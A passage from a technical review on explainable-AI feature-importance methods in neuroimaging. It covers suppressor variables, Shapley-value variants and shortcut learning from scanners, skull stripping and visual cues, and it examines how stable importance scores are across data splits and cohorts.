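*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out how popular methods score two features whose noise is correlated, when only one of them is related to the label. Most of the methods gave the unrelated feature, called a suppressor, a non-zero score. These included the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance, two kinds of Shapley values and the standard forms of layer-wise relevance propagation.

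The same thing happens in the running example. The table shows the scores for a patient with s = 1 and n = 2, so x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the model's output is 1, except that permutation importance and the pattern are for the whole group.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 3 | −2 |
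| Observational Shapley values | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 10 | 8 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The two kinds of Shapley values differ in how they fill in features whose values are not yet known. The interventional kind draws them from the whole group, regardless of the known values. The observational kind draws them only from people who share the known values. If s and n are normally distributed, the average output is 0.6 among people with x₁ = 3 and 0 among people with x₂ = 2. With both values known, the output is 1. Adding x₂ first therefore contributes nothing, while adding it second contributes 0.4, so its observational Shapley value is the average, 0.2. Observational Shapley values can thus give a suppressor a nonzero score even though they use the correlations in the data.

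A few methods did give the suppressor a score of 0, including the pattern and a plot of the model's average output among people with each value of a feature. In the running example, that plot is flat for x₂ because people who move a lot have the same average output as people who lie still.

Tests of faithfulness do not reveal that x₂ carries no information about disease. Shuffling x₂ greatly increases the model's error, and removing it and retraining cuts the explained variance from 100% to 20%, so a map that highlights x₂ would do well on both tests. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a defect of the tests, but it is the right result if the aim is to find out what the model depends on.

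The theoretical results cover a linear problem. For non-linear problems, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) used artificial images in which the pixels carrying information about the class were known. Popular methods were often no better than random scores or edge detectors at finding those pixels. Suppressors may not be the main reason. In the later watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, how much a watermark stood out affected the importance scores far more than whether the network had been trained to correct for it.

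### Remedies for networks

*PatternLocal* extends the pattern correction to non-linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a procedure with three main steps:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near one patient's scan, for example with LIME.
2. Take the real training scans and give more weight to those that resemble the patient's.
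3. Calculate the weighted covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, and divide it by the output's weighted variance plus a small constant for stability.

The researchers tested *PatternLocal* on the *XAI-TRIS* images and on slices of brain MRI with artificial lesions. It clearly beat the other importance methods on the harder non-linear images, though edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved around against correlated noise. Its maps also fitted the brain lesions better than LIME's. However, the researchers tuned every method's settings using images with known answers, which someone studying a poorly understood disease would not have.

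The size of the neighbourhood in step 2 is particularly important. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of exactly 0 for a suppressor in a worked example, but they use the covariances of the whole dataset. Within a small neighbourhood, the noise correlations mostly disappear, and so does the correction. In the running example, weighting people by a bell curve centred on the patient gives scores in the ratio 1.25 to −1 when the standard deviation is 1, which is barely better than the original weights, and 26 to −1 when it is 10. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to show the noise correlations but narrow enough for a linear model to approximate the network, and such a neighbourhood may not exist.

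A feature can matter to a disease without being associated with it on its own. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two brain regions is overactive, and each region is independently overactive in half of all people. Knowing about one region alone doesn't help predict the disease, but the two together determine it. Checking features one at a time would reject both regions, even though finding such combinations is one of the main reasons for using a network.

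Without some knowledge of what causes what, a researcher cannot always distinguish this case from suppression. The same data would arise if the disease had no effect on region 2, and region 1 were overactive whenever the disease or overactivity in region 2, but not both, was present. Region 2 would then be a suppressor.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) builds such knowledge into Shapley values. Martin and Haufe illustrate the problem with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. In their model, a reading of 135 almost certainly means diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrate and almost certainly does not after 100 grams. Observational Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is correct for interpreting the test, but a careless reader might conclude that large breakfasts protect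 against diabetes.

Their solution is to ask what a feature would say about the diagnosis if an experimenter had set the other features instead of merely observing them:

importance of j, given the set S = E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

E is an average, Y is the diagnosis, and do(S) means that someone has fixed the features in S from outside. If a doctor fixed a patient's glucose at 135 with an infusion, the reading would no longer be evidence about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast would then be irrelevant to the diagnosis, so its score is 0. Glucose keeps its importance, including the part that comes from correcting it for breakfast.

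Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no causal or other open path to the diagnosis always gets a score of 0. However, the user must supply a diagram of which variables cause which, or infer one under strong assumptions. The method also needs a new pair of models for every set of features. It does not work directly on images, because a given pixel does not represent the same thing in every image. Researchers could try it on a short table of regional brain volumes if they could agree on the diagram, but they cannot yet use it to interpret a network trained on whole scans.

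### True to the model or true to the data?

A strong objection to treating suppressors as false positives is that the model in the running example does need x₂, so a high score is correct, and the mistake lies with the reader who takes it as evidence about the disease. If another hospital's software removes the noise from x₂ but leaves it in x₁, the model's output becomes s + n, and the explained variance falls from 100% to 20%. A developer whose importance map left out x₂ would have had no warning of this drop.

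Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using a feature" means. If the patient lies still, the noise falls in both x₁ and x₂ and the output does not change, but editing x₂ alone in the data file does change the output. The model needs the measurement of movement, but its predictions do not depend on how much the patient moved. An importance score for x₂ does not distinguish these two meanings. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may use age only to allow for the normal rise in blood pressure with age, yet a doctor who saw a high score for age could easily mistake age for a risk factor.

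Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about what importance scores are for. Haufe and colleagues go too far in treating association with the disease as necessary for every common purpose, including debugging. They themselves mention developers who want to find every feature a model uses so that they can remove the rest, and those developers need to know about suppressors.

A related debate concerns two kinds of Shapley values, interventional and observational. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the interventional kind true to the model because a feature the model doesn't use always scores 0. The observational kind spreads importance among correlated features, whether or not the model uses them. If a network uses only the left hippocampus, and the right one always has the same value as the left, interventional Shapley values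 assign all the importance to the left, while observational ones assign half to each.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational feature rankings depends on the application, and they tested each where they expected it to do well. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They also took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The observational ranking found more of those 40 genes, because the model had picked only some genes from each correlated group.

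Their gene experiment is good evidence for spreading importance among correlated features, but it does not test suppressors, because the researchers calculated the response directly from the measured genes and no gene was needed to cancel noise in another. When suppressors are present, "true to the data" is too strong a description of observational scores. In the running example, the observational score for x₂ is typically about 70% as large as the one for x₁. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) reports that observational scores are also very sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of score as controversial.

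Scores that are true to the model support the use claim, one of the four claims a reader might draw from a map. Requiring a feature to be associated with the disease supports the difference claim, though for a single feature it is simpler to compare patients with controls directly. Observational Shapley values suit neither claim well, since they can assign importance to features the model ignores and to features unrelated to the disease. None of these approaches is enough to support the cause claim or the treatment claim.

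Gjølbye and colleagues describe a case where it would be dangerous to assume that a feature that helps prediction also carries information about disease. A model detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. A faithful feature-importance map highlights both regions. An engineer maintaining the system has to keep both probes working, but a surgeon who used the map to decide where to operate might remove healthy tissue.

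## Shortcuts in clinical brain data

A shortcut, unlike a suppressor, predicts the diagnosis on its own, at least in the data researchers collected, but for reasons other than the disease. A network that uses one can score well in testing and then fail at another hospital. As with a suppressor, an importance map can mislead a reader about the disease even if it accurately shows what the network uses.

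In a well-known example, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and importance maps highlighted details such as the text markers beside the body.

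Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) explains that the horse was responding to its trainer's unconscious body language. The paper also mentions a bias in a public set of brain tumour scans, which may have arisen because radiologists chose the slices.

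### Three causal diagrams

In these diagrams, an arrow means "influences".

- Confounder: diagnosis ← hospital → image brightness
- Shortcut: diagnosis → medication → brain signal
- Suppressor: disease → connection A ← head movement → connection B

In the confounder diagram, one hospital has recruited mostly patients, and its scanner produces brighter images. Brightness then predicts the diagnosis even though the disease does not affect it. The hospital is the confounder, and brightness is the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) interprets shortcut learning in general as models capturing correlations that confounders produce.

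The medication example shows that a shortcut can also arise without a confounder. Doctors prescribe a drug because of the diagnosis, and the drug changes the brain signal. A network can then detect the drug's effect instead of the disease.

The suppressor diagram shows the earlier example of head movement, in which connection B helps only by cancelling the noise in connection A.

Removing a shortcut from the data usually lowers a model's accuracy on the original data but can improve it at other hospitals, while removing a suppressor makes predictions worse wherever the noise it helps cancel occurs.

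### Scanner and hospital

Scanners differ in make, field strength, settings and image reconstruction, and these differences are very easy to detect. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE, a collection of brain scans for autism research. For 331 of them, Rahbar shrank the scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, which leaves almost no anatomical detail, and trained a simple classifier to identify the site. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the same images, predictions of sex scored only 0.33, and predictions of age explained 7% of the variation.

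A large network with random weights scored 0.96 for predicting site from full scans, about the same as two trained networks. No network scored above 0.41 for predicting age, sex or autism. Removing the effects of those three variables left at least 95% of the site score, so differences in them between sites explain little of it.

Site becomes a shortcut only if it also predicts the diagnosis, which it often does when researchers pool data. *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification* used 1,817 scans from 83 centres, but 42 of them belonged to ADNI and supplied only healthy people. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), almost all the tumour-free images in a public brain tumour collection came from one source. Even within a single study, patients and controls may be unevenly distributed across scanners, as *Machine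 Learning Recognizes Stages of Parkinson’s Disease Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging* warns about its own data.

Such a shortcut can raise accuracy substantially. *Early Diagnosis of Parkinson's Disease Through Lite HGWA-Net Model* started with 450 scans of patients and 103 of controls from one collection, then added 347 controls from another to balance the groups. A network that learned only to tell the two collections apart could label every scan from the first as a patient and every scan from the second as a control, and it would be right for 797 of the 900 scans, or 89%. The network may not have done this, but high accuracy on these data cannot rule it out.

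### Age, sex, movement and medication

If patients and controls differ in age or sex, a network can partly predict the diagnosis by estimating those traits. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, confirmed that networks could identify a person's sex from a brain scan, with F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) of 0.87 to 0.94 across three datasets.

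They then built training sets in which the balance of men and women differed between Alzheimer's patients and controls, and test sets with the opposite imbalance. Performance dropped markedly. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, as expected if the networks were using sex as a shortcut. A similar experiment with race showed a smaller drop, but the data included few Black participants.

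Head movement is harder to study because many datasets don't record it. It blurs structural scans and distorts functional ones, and Rahbar lists it as a possible part of the site signal. In Parkinson's disease, tremor may cause head movement, so a network could diagnose patients from a real symptom. Its feature-importance map would still be little help in finding where in the brain the tremor originates.

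Treatment can also leave traces in the brain. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, found high importance in deep grey matter and considered several explanations, including iron, which builds up there in Alzheimer's disease, and gadolinium, a metal in the contrast agents that doctors inject for some scans. If patients have had more of these scans than controls, gadolinium deposits could reveal who is a patient. An importance map cannot distinguish iron from gadolinium in the same tissue.

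### Brain outlines and skull stripping

Most studies process their scans before training. Skull stripping deletes everything outside the brain, and registration aligns each brain with a template. Both steps can introduce new features. Stripping leaves an artificial edge, which the software may place differently on a shrunken brain. Nonlinear registration stretches and compresses parts of the brain image, which may leave traces of the brain's original shape.

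Tinauer and colleagues used 264 scans of 128 Alzheimer's patients and 378 scans of 290 controls, all from a single scanner. They trained the same small network on whole-head scans and on skull-stripped scans, then mapped feature importance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The highest importance was in the scalp and skull for whole-head scans, and mostly at the brain's edge for skull-stripped scans.

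Importance in the skull may reflect brain shrinkage. A shrunken brain leaves more fluid between itself and the skull, so a network could use the skull to judge how much tissue is missing. The researchers concluded that their standard networks mainly measured overall volume. A simple logistic regression on three volumes (whole brain, grey matter and ventricles) had a balanced accuracy of 82.0%, almost the same as the best of those networks. The tests with known answers showed that the LRP rule used in the study can also produce false positives at high-contrast structures.

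A later experiment from the same group did not depend on maps. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used 990 ADNI scans of patients and 990 of controls, matched on age and sex. They made black-and-white copies of the scans by setting each voxel to 1 if it was brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps much of the brain's shape. They trained up to 30 networks on each version and also tested them on scans from Austria. The table gives average accuracies, and those for the black-and-white versions are from the middle of three thresholds.

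| Input | ADNI test scans | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, original brightness | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Whole head, black and white | 72.7% | 51.9% |
| Brain only, original brightness | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Brain only, black and white | 79.6% | 52.2% |

On ADNI, skull stripping raised performance by about ten points, and then removing the shades of grey lowered it by only two. The networks evidently needed little more than shape. Tinauer and colleagues call this shortcut learning, but brain shrinkage, which changes the brain's shape, is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease. The ADNI results alone don't show whether the networks used the shrinkage or an artifact of the skull-stripping software.

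The Austrian results are better evidence of a problem, because the advantage of skull stripping almost disappeared. The researchers found that stripping had produced a systematic difference in brain volume between the two cohorts, which may explain the drop. That difference cannot be the full explanation, because the black-and-white networks also fell to near chance on whole heads, which had not been stripped. Another possible cause is that the same threshold keeps different tissue on different scanners. The experiment does show that skull stripping helped on ADNI for reasons that mostly did not carry over to Austria.

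### Steering the network into the brain

In their 2022 study, Tinauer and colleagues also tried to prevent networks from using anything outside the brain. Their method, Graz+, computes an importance map for each scan during training and adds a reward for importance inside the brain:

loss = classification error − total importance inside the brain

LRP keeps the total importance constant, so increasing the share inside the brain reduces the share outside. The network still receives the whole head. The table shows balanced accuracies for three kinds of registration.

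| Registration | Whole head | Skull-stripped | Whole head with Graz+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear (whole head moved) | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Nonlinear (brain warped) | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Graz+ did best in every row, and its maps highlighted deep tissue next to the ventricles. The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because the researchers used the same held-out scans to select networks and to report their accuracy. The 86.2% accuracy also varied by about six percentage points between splits.

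The new maps are weak evidence that the networks stopped using the scalp, because training directly rewarded such maps. The LRP rule also leaves out evidence that lowers a score, so a network could in principle still use the scalp to lower scores. Altering the scalp and checking whether the predictions change would be a better test. Even a network that uses only the brain may be using gadolinium.

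*Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* steers its network towards regions that importance maps have already linked to the disease. It reports results competitive with other methods for generalizing to new cohorts. But if a shortcut influenced the maps, this training could reinforce the shortcut.

### An arrow on the screen

The clearest example in EEG comes from research on brain-computer interfaces. In the experiments that Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, analysed, an arrow told participants to imagine moving their left or right hand. A network had to work out which hand from the EEG. These labels are not diagnoses, but they allow an unusually clean test. The instruction influences the recording in two ways:

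- instruction → imagined movement → motor rhythms
- instruction → arrow → visual response

The researchers compared recordings of equal length that started either when the arrow appeared or half a second later. In a dataset of 85 people, including the arrow's appearance raised accuracy by 12.6 percentage points for DeepConvNet, a convolutional network, and by 8.9 points for REVE, a much larger pretrained network. In a second dataset of 54 people, the gains were 5.4 and 5.3 points.

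A standard method that measures the strength of brain rhythms over the whole recording did not benefit from including the arrow's appearance. When trained and tested on the same person in the first dataset, it scored 67.8% with the arrow's appearance and 67.9% without. When tested on new people, it scored about three points lower with the arrow's appearance included.

Deep networks may not be the only vulnerable models. The standard method averages over time, so a brief visual response hardly affects it. The researchers had also filtered out slow signals below 8 Hz for this method but not for the networks. They cite an earlier study in which a linear method that kept the timing distinguished left cues from right with 88.75% accuracy.

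Three attribution methods gave similar maps. In the larger dataset, when the recordings included the arrow's appearance, the networks relied mostly on the first half-second and on parietal electrodes, towards the back of the head. When the recordings excluded the arrow's appearance, importance spread across the whole trial and centred on electrodes over the motor cortex. Averages of the raw EEG, which involve no network, confirmed that left and right arrows produced different responses within about 0.2 seconds.

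The maps showed where the shortcut was, but deleting the highlighted electrodes did not remove it. After Trocellier and colleagues dropped the three parietal electrodes, DeepConvNet still scored 84.3% when the recordings included the arrow's appearance and 75.1% when they did not. Electrical activity spreads through the head, so other electrodes also picked up the visual response. Only starting the recordings later removed the shortcut.

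### When a map exposes a shortcut

The arrow was easy to find because the response to it occurred at a separate time, just as a text marker on an X-ray occupies a separate part of the image. In both cases, the viewer also knows that a sound prediction should not depend on that time or region.

Scanner differences often have no such place. If the scanner used for most patients made all grey matter 5% brighter, a network could detect this from any patch of grey matter, including the hippocampus. A faithful map would then highlight the hippocampus, which would look like a convincing sign of Alzheimer's disease. Rahbar's tiny images suggest that such broad differences are common, since the images still revealed the site when almost all local detail was gone.

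Importance maps also fail to expose a shortcut that overlaps with plausible pathology. Chen (2025), in *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models*, trained a network on structural scans of 539 autistic people and 573 controls from ABIDE. The regions with the highest importance formed a rim around the outside of the brain. Autism could affect the cortex there, but skull stripping also leaves its edge there. Chen treated the rim as evidence about the model's behaviour and did not interpret it as anatomy without further checks.

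That caution was justified, but the paper describes the midline regions on the same map less carefully, as broadly consistent with earlier autism research. The model was 76% accurate on scans from sites excluded from training, which makes a site-specific shortcut less likely. But every scan was processed with the same stripping and registration software, so this test could not rule out an effect of processing.

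Achara and colleagues saw no clear sign of the sex shortcut in their Grad-CAM maps, so they compared the rankings of brain regions. Using a baseline Alzheimer's network as the reference, they calculated how the ranks changed in a network trained on the imbalanced data and in one trained to recognise sex. If the same regions rose in both, the imbalanced network was probably using sex. In the sex experiments, the correlation between the two sets of changes ranged from 0.59 to 0.85.

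Those correlations are inflated because both sets of changes subtract the same baseline. Even if all three rankings were unrelated, the changes would have a correlation of about 0.5. Of the six comparisons, counting those for race, only three passed a permutation test designed to allow for this. The method also requires researchers to suspect a particular shortcut in advance.

### Checks that work without maps

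The most useful check is probably to train the network on data from some hospitals and test it on data from others, because a shortcut specific to the training hospitals should then stop working. The new hospitals must supply both patients and controls, which the 42 ADNI centres in the Parkinson's database could not do. Accuracy may also fall for other reasons, such as milder disease at the new hospitals. If accuracy does not fall, the network may still be using a shortcut that all the hospitals share, such as medication or an age difference.

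Researchers also need to choose their model without looking at data from the test hospital. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) notes that when models are selected fairly, methods designed to generalise to new settings rarely beat ordinary training. It acknowledges that its own training recipe was chosen after looking at data from one of the scanners.

Matching patients with similar controls removes the influence of only the matched variables. Tinauer and colleagues matched on age and sex, which meant discarding more than half of their 2,227 control scans, but they did not match on site. In their pool, one site supplied 80 control scans and no patient scans, while another supplied 40 patient scans and no control scans. Matching can also remove some of the disease's effects from the data. For example, Parkinson's patients who lie as still as healthy controls may have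 unusually mild tremor.

Researchers can also try to predict the confounder from the network's internal features, as Rahbar did for site. Success shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the network uses it for diagnosis. It also does not show that the network learned to recognise sites during training, because even untrained networks preserved the site signal. Rahbar therefore recommends repeating the test on an untrained network and on the raw scan. To test whether scanner differences affect the diagnosis, researchers could compare the disease scores of similar healthy controls from different scanners.

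If a confounder does affect the network, researchers can try to remove its influence. Traditionally, they fit a linear regression of each feature on variables such as age and subtract the predicted part. A related method, ComBat, adjusts the mean and spread of each feature at each site. Linear regression misses curved relationships. If tissue loss speeds up after 70, for example, subtracting a straight line leaves some of the age effect behind. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* also cites evidence that scanner effects in brain MRI can remain after such harmonisation.

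The model of Zhang and colleagues allows for curved relationships by dividing its internal features into three parts, for disease, covariates and individual variation. Training makes two people's covariate features more similar the closer they are in age, and also if they share a sex or site. The researchers report that this isolates the disease, but no term in their training objective directly penalises site information in the disease part, so users would need to check for it afterwards.

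Removing site information can also destroy useful information. Rahbar repeatedly trained a classifier to predict the site and deleted the combinations of features it relied on, which lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07 at the network's last stage. This did not significantly change predictions of sex or autism at new sites. But when Rahbar applied the method at every stage of a network that outlines brain structures, the overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. For the hippocampus, it fell from 0.83 to almost zero. Deleting the same number of random combinations had little effect, so the features that revealed the site also contained information about anatomy.

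No correction works if the confounder and the diagnosis coincide completely. Suppose that

feature = a × disease + b × scanner

where disease is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, and scanner is 1 for one machine and 0 for the other. If every patient was on the first machine and every control on the second, the two variables are identical, and the data determine only a + b. A pure disease effect (a = 1, b = 0) and a pure scanner effect (a = 0, b = 1) look exactly the same.

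Separating the effects of disease from those of the scanner requires data such as scans of patients and controls on the same machines, or of the same people on several machines. Rahbar cites a functional MRI study that took the second approach. It found that differences between scanners and between the people each site recruited were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

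## Stability across splits, training runs and cohorts

Scanning the same people on several machines is one way to learn whether a finding depends on how researchers collected the data. A more general check is to repeat the analysis with something changed and compare the importance scores. At least five things can change:

1. Data split: the network trains on different patients from the same cohort.
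2. Random seed: it trains on the same patients from different starting weights.
3. Attribution method: the trained network stays the same, but another method scores its features.
4. Preprocessing: the scans go through different software, or a different atlas divides the brain into regions.
5. Cohort: the patients come from elsewhere, usually with other scanners.

Agreement under one of these changes is little evidence of agreement under another. For example, three attribution methods may give the same map for one network, while a second network trained on the same scans gives a different one.

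### Measuring agreement

Rank correlation compares the order of the features. With n features and no ties, and with dᵢ for the difference between feature i's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The size of the scores doesn't matter.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) also depends on their size. For two sets of scores a and b over N features, it is

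ICC = Σᵢ (aᵢ − m)(bᵢ − m) / (N × v)

where m and v are the mean and variance of both sets pooled together. The scores (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a rank correlation of 1 but an ICC of only 0.125. If researchers first standardise each set, the ICC becomes an ordinary correlation.

Readers often care only about the top-ranked features, and two coefficients measure how much two lists of these overlap. The Dice coefficient is the number of features the lists share, divided by their average length. The Jaccard index is the number shared divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two top-ten lists with five features in common have a Dice coefficient of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33. How good these values are depends on how many features there were to choose from. Two random lists of ten share five features on average when drawn from 20 brain regions, but almost never share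 any when drawn from 6,670 connections.

A model can also be unstable even when its ten most important features are stable. *Connectivity-Based Pain Recognition from fNIRS* (2026) detects pain from brain blood flow using 700 features, and examines which of them most often reach the top ten. It cautions that this does not show that the other 690 would reappear, and recommends computing the Jaccard index for the whole set. Another option, from *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* (2023), is to draw many subsamples of the patients and report the share in which a feature's importance is statistically significant.

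### Overlapping training sets

Many studies measure stability by comparing the models already trained for cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on four fifths of the patients, so any two training sets share 75% of their patients. With ten folds, they share 89%. This overlap makes similar importance scores likely.

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used a linear model to predict cognitive test scores from brain connections. The intraclass correlation (ICC) of the model's weights was above 0.98 between the folds of ten-fold cross-validation, whose training sets overlap, but below 0.2 between two groups with no one in common.

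### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure shrinkage of the left and right hippocampus. Each equals the true shrinkage s plus a small independent error. If s has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.01, a linear model can recover s in many ways. The last column gives the activation pattern, the correction for suppressors described earlier.

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Variance in s explained | Pattern |
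|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99% | (1, 0.99) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 99.5% | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 99% | (0.99, 1) |
| (2, −1) | 95% | (0.97, 0.94) |

A test on a few hundred patients could hardly detect a difference in accuracy between the first three models. Yet someone reading the weights would conclude from the first model that only the left hippocampus matters, and from the third that only the right one does. The fourth model is almost as accurate, and its negative weight might suggest that shrinkage on the right protects against disease.

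Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models results. If another hospital's software measures the right hippocampus badly, the first model will work there and the third will fail, even though they performed equally well in the original test.

In every row of the table, the weights add up to 1, so the importance of the pair is stable even though the importance of each feature is not. The pattern is also nearly the same in every row, because it depends on how each feature varies with the model's output, and the four outputs are almost identical. The correction should therefore make importance scores more stable when features are strongly correlated, as they usually are in brain data.

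### How reliable are the weights?

Tian and Zalesky used scans of healthy Americans aged 22 to 37. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, trained a model on each half and compared the weights. They did this 100 times. Each model's input was 70,500 correlations between pairs of brain regions.

The three regression models predicted cognition modestly, with average correlations between predicted and actual scores of 0.14 to 0.32. Their weights agreed poorly. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.16 to 0.25 for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a person's score from people with similar brain connections, 0.11 to 0.15 for ordinary ridge regression, and 0.01 to 0.04 for lasso. The example of the two hippocampi helps explain this order. Ridge penalises the squares of the weights, which favours sharing weight between similar features. Lasso penalises their absolute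 sizes, so it tends to keep whichever of two similar features fits slightly better in a given sample and drop the other.

Refitting ridge and lasso to the same people gave an ICC above 0.99, so the random seed did not cause the instability. These models have essentially one best solution for a given dataset. Because a deep network can fit the same data about equally well in many ways, its scores have a further source of instability that the study did not measure.

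The same connections gave much more reliable weights for predicting sex (ICC 0.29 to 0.48), so noisy measurements of the connections cannot be the whole explanation. Tian and Zalesky suggest that people may solve cognitive tasks in different ways. Several sets of connections would then predict performance about equally well, and the mix of people in the sample would determine which set the model learns. Something similar could happen with a diagnosis that covers several subtypes, though Tian and Zalesky warn that their results may not carry over to diagnostic models.

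The correction raised the average ICC to between 0.18 and 0.39 for cognition, but it also made the results vary much more from split to split. Multiplying the weights by the features' covariances pulls them towards the strongest pattern of variation in the data. The corrected patterns of two models can therefore become nearly identical or nearly opposite, depending on whether their weights lean in the same direction along that pattern. In one typical split, after the correction, the temporal cortex counted most towards high fluid intelligence in one half, and the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the other, so separate studies of the two halves could have reached different but plausible conclusions.

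Doubling the sample to 800 helped only a little. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) used scans of 5,260 unrelated children from 21 American sites to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. They formed the two halves from different sites. The table gives average results for kernel ridge regression with about 2,630 children in each half. "Single connections" means correlating each connection with the outcome separately, without a predictive model.

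| Outcome | Accuracy (correlation) | ICC, raw weights | ICC, single connections | ICC, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Personality | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Mental health | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Raw weights were unreliable even with data from 2,630 children, and corrected weights from only 200 children were more reliable. Correcting the weights therefore improved reliability more than a thirteenfold increase in sample size, which few clinical studies could achieve.

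An ICC of 0.75, which is excellent by a common convention, is too low to single out individual connections. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75, only about a third of the connections in the top 1% in one half will also be in the top 1% in the other.

The result for mental health needs even more caution. A correlation of 0.07 means the model explained about 0.5% of the variation between children, yet its corrected weights were fairly reliable, possibly because the correction favours strong, widespread patterns, including artefacts. For example, if children with attention problems move their heads slightly more, both halves could yield the same movement pattern. Chen and colleagues discarded the parts of each scan with the most movement, which makes this less likely but does not exclude it.

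### Accuracy and reliability

Tian and Zalesky found a trade-off between accuracy and reliability. When they divided the brain into 300 components, the ICC for cognition was below 0.1. With 15 components it rose above 0.3, but accuracy fell by 9% to 45%. Chen and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they compared 36 outcome measures. Models that predicted a measure more accurately had more reliable weights, and the correlation between accuracy and reliability was 0.97 for raw weights and 0.78 for corrected ones.

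These results are compatible. An outcome with a strong link to the brain is easier to predict and also constrains the weights more tightly. Dividing the brain more finely adds some information, but also many near-duplicate features, so more combinations of weights can produce the same prediction. Chen and colleagues saw no clear relationship between accuracy and reliability when they compared types of model for the same outcome. Ordinary ridge regression predicted cognition better than kernel ridge regression (0.25 against 0.16), but its corrected weights were slightly less reliable (0.68 against 0.75). Choosing the most accurate model therefore does not guarantee the most reliable importance scores.

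### Retraining Alzheimer's networks

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, studied convolutional networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from grey matter maps. They trained one network on each of five cross-validation splits, then searched for the smallest set of voxels where artificially restoring grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy.

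The five networks performed about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 86% to 90% on the same test patients. Each network's five most important regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the neighbouring strip of cortex. The fusiform gyrus appeared for four networks and the amygdala for three. The putamen, pallidum, thalamus and inferior temporal gyrus appeared once each. On this evidence, it is fairly safe to say that such networks rely on the medial temporal lobe, but a claim about the thalamus would have depended on which network the researchers trained.

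The team also repeated the search for each trained network with patients from an Australian cohort. Each network's two maps had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means the same distribution over regions. For comparison, maps made from single scans had an average similarity of 0.94 for the same patient at different visits and 0.80 for different patients. Changing the patients therefore changed the map little when the network stayed the same. This is a weaker test than training a new network on the Australian scans, because a new network could have learned to rely on other regions.

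Retraining the network had a larger effect. In their later review, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues report that it produced different maps with no change in performance. They call this a lack of robustness in the network, and underspecification is the likely reason.

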